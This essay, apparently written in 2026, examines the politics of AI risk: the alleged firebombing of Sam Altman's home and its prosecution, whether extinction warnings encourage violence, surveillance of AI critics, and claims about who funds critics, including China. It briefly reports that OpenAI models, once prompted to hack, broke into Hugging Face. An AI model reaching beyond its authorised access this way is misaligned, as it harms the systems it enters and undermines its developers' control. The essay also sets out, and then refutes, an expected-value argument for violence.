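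Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, criticized both the warnings about AI and the people making them in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay he published in June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that because it isn't alive it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. He also complained that those who warned of extinction had no testable hypothesis. He wrote that some of them were paid to be doomers, and that concern about AI risk had become a cult much like earlier movements that expected the apocalypse.

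The question about testing is a good one, and critics cannot fully answer it because nobody can run the experiment. They can test some intermediate claims, such as the claim that a capable system with a goal will pursue it in ways its developers did not authorise. OpenAI's models did this when they broke into Hugging Face, but only after OpenAI had prompted them to hack, so the incident is limited confirmation. It still counts against Andreessen's argument, because the models pursued an objective without being alive.

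The cult comparison is accurate for at least one small group, the Zizians. Its members came out of the Bay Area's rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning, many of whom worry about AI. US authorities have linked the group to several killings between 2022 and 2025. The Zizians had turned against the rationalists by 2019, when police arrested several members of the group at a protest outside a rationalist organisation's retreat. The group's existence gives the community reason to watch for others like it, but it is very weak evidence about Hinton or the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement.

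By 2026 people were using "doomer" much more broadly. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a writer for the partisan newsletter Dossier described a "doomer" plan to become the gatekeepers of AI. The writer accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of being part of the plan and Sam Altman of OpenAI of helping him, because both men had endorsed slowing the most advanced development. Used this way, the word covers more or less anyone who wants AI regulated, even the heads of the two companies that Coxon was criticising.

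Some writers use "doomer" without hostility. Koçak and colleagues call the two camps "doomers" and "boomers". In April 2026, however, Fortune called a man accused of attempted arson "a 20-year-old AI doomer" in its headline for an Associated Press report.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to a metal gate, and security staff put the fire out. Federal investigators allege that less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). They say police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document. Nobody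 was hurt in either place.

Prosecutors say that in the document, Moreno-Gama wrote about "our impending extinction", threatened Altman and listed the names and addresses of executives at AI companies. He also allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he should lead by example.

He had also published six long posts on Substack between January and March. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes one of them, "A Eulogy for Man", in which he argued that advanced civilisations have tended to conquer weaker ones, and that humanity was building its own conqueror because "a few insecure men at the top decided so". He then asked whether people should simply let this happen, and praised two figures, the Martyr and the Warrior. The Warrior is willing to kill as well as die for his ideas.

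Some of the industry's supporters blamed its critics within days of the attempted firebombing. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a technology investor, wrote on X that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Other users replied that AI executives had themselves warned of disaster and mass unemployment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI without naming a side. OpenAI was milder than Krishnan and said violence was wrong whichever side of the debate it targeted.

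Altman initially suspected a different cause, a critical profile of him that The New Yorker had published that week. He called the article "incendiary", and later withdrew the word. His theory is unlikely, because Moreno-Gama had been writing about extinction for months before the profile appeared. Altman also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked everyone to calm the rhetoric.

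### How PauseAI and Stop AI answered

Moreno-Gama had used online forums run by both main protest groups. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. By its account, he joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators flagged one as ambiguous. In December 2025 he had written, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that the group would ban anyone who called for violence. According to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, his username was "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*.

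This is PauseAI's own account, and the group had strong reason to minimise the connection, but two details make it more credible. Its moderators had already challenged the message that looks worst. After the attack, a moderator who had begun deleting his posts, as the group usually does when it bans someone, stopped because investigators might need them. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, was on her way to a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the news broke. She told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that critics had "really smeared" her group by linking it to the attack.

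Stop AI said that Moreno-Gama had joined its forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025. Elmore had earlier expelled Kirchner and his co-founder from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in their protests. PauseAI had therefore enforced its rule well before anyone attacked Altman, but the movement can't claim that it never produced a dangerous person.

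### The prosecution

California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives, but the US attorney, Craig Missakian, said the government would treat the attack as "an act of domestic terrorism", according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026).

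The man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's house pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reports that his public defender, Diamond Ward, said prosecutors had overcharged him to "curry favor" with Altman, and that he had been advocating peaceful measures against AI before a mental health crisis. A prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, and Ward replied that the state was not yet entitled to more. She said he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, according to Courthouse News.

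At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time. The court heard that his diagnosis would allow him to seek diversion, which is treatment in place of ordinary prosecution, but that his lawyers were not pursuing it. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. Both sides' claims about his state of mind still came from lawyers, and no jury had heard them.

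### Can certainty about extinction make violence seem justified?

Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, puts the complaint against the critics more carefully than Krishnan does. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence. But she argues that when prominent people insist extinction is imminent, some young, anxious followers looking for a purpose may be driven to extreme action, even if nobody tells them to.

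The reasoning she fears starts with a person who believes that AI will almost certainly kill all eight billion people alive, and that killing one executive would reduce the chance of this by a tenth of a percentage point. If that person counts only expected lives, the murder may look like a duty, because by their estimate it would save eight million lives on average.

The weak part of this calculation is the assumption that the killing would reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. OpenAI has other leaders and several competitors, so the death of one executive would probably do little to slow development. It could also raise the risk, by discrediting the critics or by persuading governments to treat them as a security threat. Research on whether a violent fringe helps or harms a movement is mixed. If the killing raised the risk by a tenth of a percentage point instead, the same arithmetic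 would give an expected loss of eight million lives. Believing that extinction is likely is no reason to think that a particular attack would prevent it. If anything, someone who thinks catastrophe is 99% certain because many companies are racing should expect very little from stopping one of them. Most moral theories also forbid murder for reasons that do not depend on the arithmetic.

A proposal for government action can be taken as encouragement for individual violence. In Time magazine in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of extinction for two decades, called for an international agreement to stop training large models and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, as they enforce many treaties and laws, with the threat of force. He has also said that violence by individuals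 would be wrong and useless. But a reader who believes that governments will do nothing may remember only the idea of bombing data centres.

So the argument for private violence is bad, but Weiss-Blatt's claim is about whether people will find it persuasive. Some evidence supports her. Moreno-Gama wrote about extinction, and asked what a person should do about it, before he allegedly acted. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, divides historical opposition to technology into fears for people's livelihoods, for human relationships and nature, and for humanity's survival. It associates a particularly violent strain of extremism with the last of these. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* describes how radical environmentalism also acquired an apocalyptic element as it grew.

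But one man who may have been psychotic is weak evidence for a general rule. Millions of people have heard that AI could cause human extinction, some of them from Altman himself, and very few have attacked anyone. Some of the violence also had other sources. Days before the firebombing, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". Police had not named a suspect or a motive, but the note concerned a local grievance, not superintelligence.

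Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, probably has the most sensible view. He rejected the idea that the safety community was to blame, but said that arguments with such high stakes can be misread as a licence for extreme action, and that preventing this takes continuous work. That could mean stating how uncertain a forecast is, telling frightened people what they can lawfully do, and monitoring forums, as PauseAI and Stop AI did. Stop AI co-leader Valerie Sizemore also told Goldman that nonviolent protest gives people "something other than violence to do".

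### Responsibility for an act, a climate and an argument

Krishnan's accusation conflates several kinds of responsibility. Whoever threw the Molotov cocktail is responsible for throwing it, subject to what the courts decide about his mental state. Incitement is much narrower than Krishnan's use of the word suggests. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, speech counts as incitement only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Forecasting extinction within a decade clearly does not meet that test.

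Responsibility for a climate of opinion is weaker and shared by many people. A speaker who portrays named individuals as murderers, excuses earlier attacks or insists that peaceful efforts are hopeless bears more of it than one who estimates a risk and gives reasons. Executives who raise money by predicting upheaval bear some too. Officials would as well if people with ordinary complaints came to believe that nobody would listen. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, author of *Stop the Machines*, a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers who broke machines, turned to violence after their concerns were ignored.

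How much blame a warning deserves also depends on whether it is right. If there really is a substantial chance that AI will kill everyone, people have to be able to say so, despite the small risk that a listener will react violently. If the claim is careless or exaggerated, its author has created that risk for no good reason. Critics therefore have good reason not to claim more certainty than they have. Krishnan also cannot settle the matter by pointing to the attack, because the attack did not change how likely it is that AI could cause extinction.

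### "Anti-tech violent extremism"

Police and intelligence agencies had begun to use their own label. In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Analysts at New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that disruption from AI over the next five years might lead to large protests that turn into civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Over 1,000 leaked government pages*, the bureau's term does not appear in the FBI's or Homeland Security's public guides to domestic extremism.

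Some of the material concerns real threats. SITE Intelligence, a private company that monitors extremists, told fusion centres that one user of a "neo-Luddite" Discord server had called for violence against technology executives and power plants. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*, analysts in Western Pennsylvania warned that foreign governments, criminals or extremists might target data centres.

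Other material concerns lawful protest, some of which had little to do with AI. According to *Anti-Tech Extremism Worries the Same Federal Government That's Been Fueling Anti-Tech Extremism* (Brown, 2026), staff at a fusion centre in Northern Virginia reported in March on "Tesla Takedown" demonstrations against Elon Musk and a "Break Up With Tech Rager" organised by a group that opposes investment in the Israeli arms maker Elbit.

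*Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a December 2025 bulletin from Philadelphia's fusion centre. The bulletin shows how analysts can infer a terrorist threat from angry posts. Analysts there judged that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centres, and listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. Their examples included an internet user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme and references to the anti-robot movement in *Dune*. They acknowledged that they had no specific information about any plan to attack in the area.

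The *Dune* reference looks less silly in hindsight, since the man arrested four months later had taken his username from the book. But an indicator is useful only if it is much more common among dangerous people than among harmless ones. *Dune* has sold millions of copies, and about seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre near their homes. If police treated every joke or objection as a sign of risk, almost everyone they watched would be harmless, and they would have less time for someone who asks on a forum whether he will be banned for talking about violence.

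Brown, who writes for the libertarian magazine Reason, thinks some worry about vandalism or violence is reasonable, but expects officials to use the category to justify watching group chats and peaceful protests. She also blames politicians of both parties for years of stoking hostility to technology companies. *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026), in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, similarly argues that the label is an easy way to silence opponents.

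Fusion centres had also circulated an invitation to a lecture by Lubrano, whose book covers admirers of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", along with anarchists, eco-extremists and neo-fascists. Lubrano defines anti-tech extremism much more narrowly than the agencies do. In a discussion reported in *Anti-tech extremism* (Combs, 2025), he said these extremists think technology is a single system that is beyond reform and can only be dismantled by hastening its collapse. PauseAI believes almost the opposite, since it wants governments to regulate AI. Lubrano told WIRED that anti-technology violence was unacceptable, but should not become "an excuse to securitize AI" and silence people who criticise its direction. To securitise an issue is to treat it as a matter for the security services instead of ordinary politics.

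### The eco-terrorism precedent

The American campaign against "eco-terrorism" in the 2000s also began with serious crimes. Ron Arnold, an ally of the logging and mining industries, popularised the word in the 1980s. In 1998 members of the Earth Liberation Front burned down buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado, causing about $12 million in damage. By the mid-2000s the FBI attributed more than 1,200 criminal incidents since 1990 to animal-rights and environmental extremists. In 2005 John Lewis, a senior FBI official, told a Senate committee that this movement was the country's leading domestic terrorism threat. Its members had burned a great deal of property but had not killed anyone in the United States, whereas an anti-government extremist had murdered 168 people in Oklahoma City only ten years earlier.

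Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act the following year, with support from biomedical research organisations whose members had received threats from activists. The Act replaced a weaker law of 1992 and covers businesses that use or sell animals, including laboratories, farms and shops. It forbids damaging such a business's property, or putting someone connected with it in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, in order to interfere with the business. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the wording was too vague. Critics particularly feared that "loss" of property could include lost profits, in which case a successful boycott would count as terrorism.

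The Act exempts peaceful protest, and the courts have read the Act fairly narrowly. In 2010 a federal judge in California dismissed charges against four activists who had demonstrated at researchers' homes, because prosecutors had not specified what they had done that was criminal. In 2014 an appeals court threw out a challenge by five other activists because their fear of prosecution was too speculative. Another appeals court upheld the law in 2017, in a case against two men who had released about 2,000 mink from a fur farm. Nobody can easily count the people the law deterred from protesting. Critics were right that its wording invited overreach, but their worst prediction did not come true.

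The label did more damage in investigations, where nobody had to convince a judge. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed FBI inquiries into groups such as Greenpeace and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals. He found that the grounds for some of the inquiries were weak, and that the FBI had filed cases about nonviolent civil disobedience under "acts of terrorism", but he did not find that agents had chosen the groups for their political views. The same year, Pennsylvania Governor Ed Rendell apologised because a state contractor had been writing threat reports on opponents of gas drilling.

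AI's critics have so far given the authorities less to act on than the arsonists did, because there has been no organised sabotage campaign. There have been some serious isolated cases, and if prosecutors are right about Moreno-Gama, he attempted something the Earth Liberation Front never did. Federal prosecutors also say that opposition to data centres was one motive behind a foiled plot to attack a fighting event at the White House in June, according to The National (2026). By April, researchers at Princeton had counted at least six threats or acts of harassment against local officials over AI within a year.

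A current proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals, has raised fears similar to those about the 2006 Act. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that industry groups want the designation, which would let companies and federal police exchange more information about American citizens. His sources predict that its main effect would be more surveillance of critics, but the headline presents this as the industry's purpose. One of the documents he cites comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has mostly campaigned for AI safeguards. Its president, Brad Carson, also co-founded Public First, the network that Anthropic has funded. If surveillance were the purpose, at least some supporters of the designation would be asking the government to spy on their own side. They may have overlooked how police could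 use it, as people who only wanted to protect laboratories from arson may have done in 2006.

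## Are the critics funded by rivals, billionaires or China?

AI companies, investors and officials have said that safety critics are funded by competing companies, a few rich philanthropists or the Chinese government. Philanthropists do give critics a lot of money. Anthropic is the only frontier developer that has openly funded a campaign for stricter rules on a large scale. Chinese operators have run some propaganda against American data centres, but almost nobody saw the parts that investigators have traced.

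A critic's funding matters most when people have to take the critic's word, as with the affiliated experts in the fight over SB 1047. It also matters when people count supporters, because groups with the same donor may not have independent opinions.

### Competing companies

Encode and several other small nonprofits opposed OpenAI's plan to change from a nonprofit-controlled company into a more ordinary business. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed some of them. Its attorney Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know who funded the groups and whether those backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. OpenAI suspected Elon Musk or Meta of funding them.

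OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, was suing to stop its restructuring, and in December 2024 Encode filed a brief supporting his request for a court order. Meta asked California's attorney general to block the restructuring the same month. But critics could oppose it for their own reasons, and OpenAI's evidence of a financial link was poor. One clue was that the chair of a group called CANI lived in a house owned by a company named Tesla Place, LLC. The couple who owned the company explained that they had named it after the street, which used to be Tesla Street. The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta.

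The answer to O'Leary's question involves Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, rather than Musk or Meta. According to The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, Encode's backers include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away Tallinn's money. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so at least one person behind Encode's money has had a stake in a competitor of OpenAI. He had been funding work on AI risk for about a decade by then, so the investment is unlikely to explain his views. Another backer, the Future of Life Institute, received $10 million from Musk in 2015, but that was months before he helped found OpenAI and eight years before he started a rival to it.

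The evidence OpenAI has made public therefore does not support the claim about Musk and Meta. Even if the claim were true, it would not matter much, because Encode objected that a charity might give up control of something valuable, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could examine that concern regardless of who paid Encode's staff. Encode had also disclosed its supporters.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a rival that funds criticism. Its $20 million gift to Public First Action supports a campaign for rules that would also bind OpenAI. The public knows about the gift only because Anthropic announced it, since Public First Action is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

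### The philanthropists

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until 2026, and others speak of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". They mean a network in which a few donors, mostly with ties to effective altruism, pay for the research, advocacy and lobbying that make AI seem dangerous. Much of the money does come from a handful of sources.

| Funder | Whose money | Scale | Links to AI developers |
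|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025) | Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna | More than $4 billion to all causes since 2014, including over $300 million for AI safety by 2023 | Gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017; Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | About $34 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI | Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round |
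| Future of Life Institute | Mainly Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | A 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, worth about $665 million on paper | $10 million from Musk in 2015 |
| Anthropic | Its own funds | $20 million to Public First Action in 2026 | Is one |

These sums cover different periods and purposes, so adding them up would not show how much is spent on criticising AI. Coefficient Giving also pays for malaria nets and animal welfare, and much of its AI money goes to technical research that the companies use.

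Sacks and his allies are right that the funding is concentrated, and an organisation that depends on one donor will hesitate to conclude that the donor's main worry is unfounded. Abdalla and Abdalla made the same argument about professors who take money from technology companies, and it applies equally to donors worried about extinction. The Stanford Review reports that Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute are all among the largest donors to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Because their funding overlaps so much, agreement among the groups in this network is weaker evidence than agreement among groups with separate funders would be.

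If these donors wanted to halt AI, it was odd to give OpenAI $30 million and help Anthropic start. Some critics complain that the philanthropists helped begin the race they now warn about. The charge also hardly applies to critics who never needed the grants, such as Hinton and Bengio, who were famous long before they warned about extinction. On 28 July 2026, about 1,300 employees of the American frontier laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. The nonprofits Encode and Guidelight AI Standards helped organise it, but the signatories draw salaries, and often shares, from the companies they want slowed.

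The Stanford Review makes the strongest version of the accusation, arguing that effective altruists used the Hugging Face break-in, the employees' letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation in a "premeditated" campaign for a slowdown. Some of its evidence is good. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread on X from an account less than a week old with no followers. Within 15 minutes, three accounts had reposted the thread, including those of Encode's general counsel and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had backed SB 1047. Coxon had certainly planned his announcement and may well have told allies about it, as a careful whistleblower would. This doesn't show that anyone told him what to say, and nobody in the network made OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face.

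The rest of the article relies mainly on association. It links people through old forum accounts, housemates, marriages and former partners, and some of the links are wrong. It describes Tallinn as the current leader of the Future of Life Institute, whose president is Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist. It calls Jason Crawford an effective altruist, although he is best known for the "progress" movement, which wants technology to advance faster. The same method would link the Review to Peter Thiel, the technology investor who co-founded it, but that link would not show whether the Review's facts are right.

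In October 2025 Sacks made a separate charge against Anthropic, accusing it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Companies usually pursue it by supporting rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. SB 53 doesn't fit this pattern well, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, including Anthropic.

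The charge fits a coordinated slowdown better, since a slowdown may help the leading company stay ahead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for one on 12 September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company endorsed his essay within hours. Their support makes it less likely that the plan favours Anthropic over its main competitors, though it could still favour all four over newcomers. Two days later Trump wrote that industry leaders were asking for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the charge that Anthropic supports strict regulation as a business strategy.

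The claim about philanthropists is broadly accurate, and most of the funding is publicly disclosed because the main funders publish lists of their grants. This funding matters when judging how much weight to give agreement among safety organisations, but it has no bearing on whether a particular forecast or investigation is correct.

### Senator Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

In November 2024 Ted Cruz, who was about to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about foreign influence on American AI policy. He asked whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent. Foreign agents must register under US law because they do political work at the direction of a foreign power or organisation. The centre was helping the British government's AI Safety Institute run a conference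 in San Francisco on companies' safety plans.

The legal theory had some basis, because the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) defines a "foreign principal" to include foreign organisations as well as governments, so a British nonprofit that lobbied Americans could fall within it. But the Act exempts genuine academic and scientific work, and talking about safety plans at a conference is very different from covert lobbying. The centre's largest funder has also been an American foundation, Open Philanthropy, which complicates the claim of foreign influence. The Justice Department has not announced any case against the centre.

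### Did China act against American data centres?

In spring 2026, investors and officials began saying that China was behind local opposition to data centres. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told an industry event in May that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money", according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). In early June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and two of Trump's technology advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns.

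On 4 June, Trump rejected the idea that China was funding opposition to data centers in the US, telling reporters that the Chinese "do things to us, and we do things to them", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026). He later said that China was "a big part of it".

There was some Chinese activity. On 10 June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The users of both wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and hid their location. One cluster produced short comments and images blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, which fake accounts posted on X as the views of ordinary Americans. OpenAI thought the operators of this cluster probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments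 as clients. The other cluster mostly attacked American tariffs and had links to fake accounts that posted false complaints about compromised ChatGPT data.

OpenAI did not conclude that China's central government had ordered either campaign, and it could not establish who employed the people behind the tariff posts. Five days later, in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, described the same people as working "on behalf of Beijing". That may be right, but it is a stronger claim than OpenAI's evidence supports.

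In August, X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about data centres and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). In a similar campaign in 2022, a Chinese network used fake accounts to attack an Australian company's plan to process rare earths in Texas, a business that China dominates.

The most serious evidence concerns Neville Roy Singham, an American millionaire who moved to Shanghai after selling his software company and who funds left-wing groups in the United States. His network moved about $278 million into six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. A New York Times investigation in 2023 found that groups in the network shared staff and published material that closely followed the Chinese government's positions. Fox News reported in *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*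 that several of the nonprofits, including the antiwar group CodePink, had campaigned against data centres and against limits on chip exports. Congressional committees are investigating, which seems reasonable. But the $278 million funded all of these groups' work, most of which had nothing to do with AI.

### Did the campaigns reach anyone?

The operations that OpenAI and X found probably reached very few people. OpenAI rated the tariff campaign in the lowest category of a six-level scale for influence operations, meaning its posts stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further. It published no rating for the data-centre campaign, but concluded that neither campaign had gained much genuine engagement. Ben Nimmo, who leads the company's threat investigations, told reporters that the debate already existed and that he saw no sign the Chinese operators had succeeded in interfering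 with it. OpenAI builds data centres and was a target of one of the campaigns, so these conclusions went against its own interest.

The accounts on X made up 0.1% of the suspected Chinese accounts that the company identified. If their operators had cared much about data centres, they would presumably have assigned more accounts to the subject. Alethea, a firm that tracks disinformation, counted about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026, or about four a day in total. Much of the Chinese material boasted about China's progress, apparently for readers at home. Russia was more aggressive, and a Russian operation published two fake stories about a data-centre company in Armenia.

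Some foreign pages found an audience. One called "Indiana Life", run from Bangladesh, had 44,000 followers and warned repeatedly that data centres would harm the state, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). Kansas had a similar page. Alethea thought such pages were farming engagement, meaning they were trying to make money by posting whatever attracted clicks. If so, they show that Americans were already eager to read about data centres.

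These findings cover only operators who used OpenAI's own products, and a competent Chinese agency would probably use Chinese models on its own computers. OpenAI itself remarked on the irony that these operators had chosen American AI. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence at Clemson University, told NPR "We haven't found much", but added that he could not rule out secret payments to influencers. China may therefore have run a better campaign that nobody has noticed.

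### Did China cause the opposition?

Even if there were a hidden campaign, it would be a poor explanation for an opinion that about seven in ten Americans share. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant who used to work for Twitter, told Axios that when the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of New York agree on something, it is "probably not a Chinese psyop". Ben Green of the University of Michigan told Fortune (2026) that anyone who doubted the opposition should go to a council meeting.

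The main attempt to measure foreign influence came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes cryptocurrency. In May it published a report that linked Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and Singham's network to the campaign against data centres. A second report in June examined 21 local campaigns across 14 states that the Party for Socialism and Liberation had taken part in. The leaders of this small communist party overlap with those of Singham's nonprofits. The institute counted ten temporary bans, one permanent ban and four rejected or withdrawn projects, which together had delayed or blocked $23.6 billion of investment.

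Andy Masley examines both reports in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*. He defends data centres and thinks the opposition to them is mistaken, so he had every reason to welcome proof that China was behind it. His main objection to the $23.6 billion figure is that it adds up the projects that failed or stalled where the party campaigned, whether or not the campaigning was the cause. He recalls from his years of protesting in Washington that the party turns up at nearly every large protest to recruit, so it will be present at many victories it did nothing to bring about.

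Some of the cases are weak. In DeForest, Wisconsin, a residents' group led the campaign and the party provided support. Tucson rejected a $3.6 billion project, about 15% of the institute's total, but the project has since moved to land outside the city and is going ahead. Masley accepts that Prince George's County in Maryland is a real example. The party led the campaign there, trained residents to canvass and organised a petition with 20,000 signatures, after which the county executive paused permits. But the institute did not show that Singham funds the party, which is older than his network. It also wrote that opposition to data centres is "real and mostly homegrown", which politicians who cite its figures tend to leave out.

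Another commonly cited figure is the more than $2 billion that foreign donors gave to American advocacy groups. Masley traced the money to wealthy Europeans and their foundations, such as the Swiss businessman Hansjörg Wyss. They gave mostly to climate, conservation and other progressive causes over ten years or more, and some of the groups they funded later opposed data centres. Burgum's phrase "foreign-sourced dark money" is partly fair, because one of Wyss's funds does not generally have to reveal its contributors. But the donors have no meaningful connection to China, and most of the giving came before the data centre boom.

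Senator Tom Cotton nevertheless cited the $2 billion in a letter of 10 June asking the Justice Department to investigate a foreign network "led by the Chinese Communist Party". He also complained that Bernie Sanders had invited two Chinese scholars to a panel on existential risk. Sanders told Broadband Breakfast that Cotton should talk to people in small Republican towns about their electricity bills (*Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash*, 2026).

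Sanders first demanded a national halt to new data centres after more than 230 environmental groups called for one in December 2025. Masley checked the signatories and found two with loose ties to Singham's circle. Sanders's later bill would also ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent AI safeguards, including China, so it seems unlikely that Chinese agents arranged it.

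The clearest false accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is investing in a huge data centre in Utah. He said his team had found that the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and the consultancy Elevate Strategies were "cells" working for China. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax filings and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly what it had been for a decade, which is hard to reconcile with receiving millions from Beijing. On 25 June O'Leary said he had "no evidence" that either organisation, or the people he had named, received Chinese money. Most of those he had accused sued him for defamation. He has agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its planned size, after the president of Utah's Senate raised concerns.

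The China claim is right that foreign activity exists but almost certainly wrong that it caused the opposition. It is also mostly irrelevant to the complaints. The fake accounts that OpenAI found posted links to genuine news stories about electricity prices, and a Chinese contractor sharing those stories does not make them less true.

China also appears in arguments unrelated to protest funding. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, calls China an "all-purpose bogeyman" for arguing against slowing down AI. He cites WIRED reporting that a group with technology-industry backers paid influencers to present China as a technological threat.

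### Trump's posts and the Justice Department notice

On 14 September, less than a week after Coxon resigned, Trump wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. The same day he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a ‘conspiracy’* (2026). China may well be pleased when a Virginia county rejects a data centre, but that does not show that China was involved. Reuters' *Trump says there is a ‘sick conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026) reports that he also said the government could regulate and prosecute AI companies, so critics were not his only target.

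Two days later the Justice Department publicly reminded people that anyone who acts "at the direction or control of a foreign government or foreign principal" without registering faces civil and criminal liability, including up to five years in prison. The department listed demonstrations among the activities that could require registration. The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents* also quotes the department's assurance that it would not act against "anyone's constitutionally protected right to free speech".

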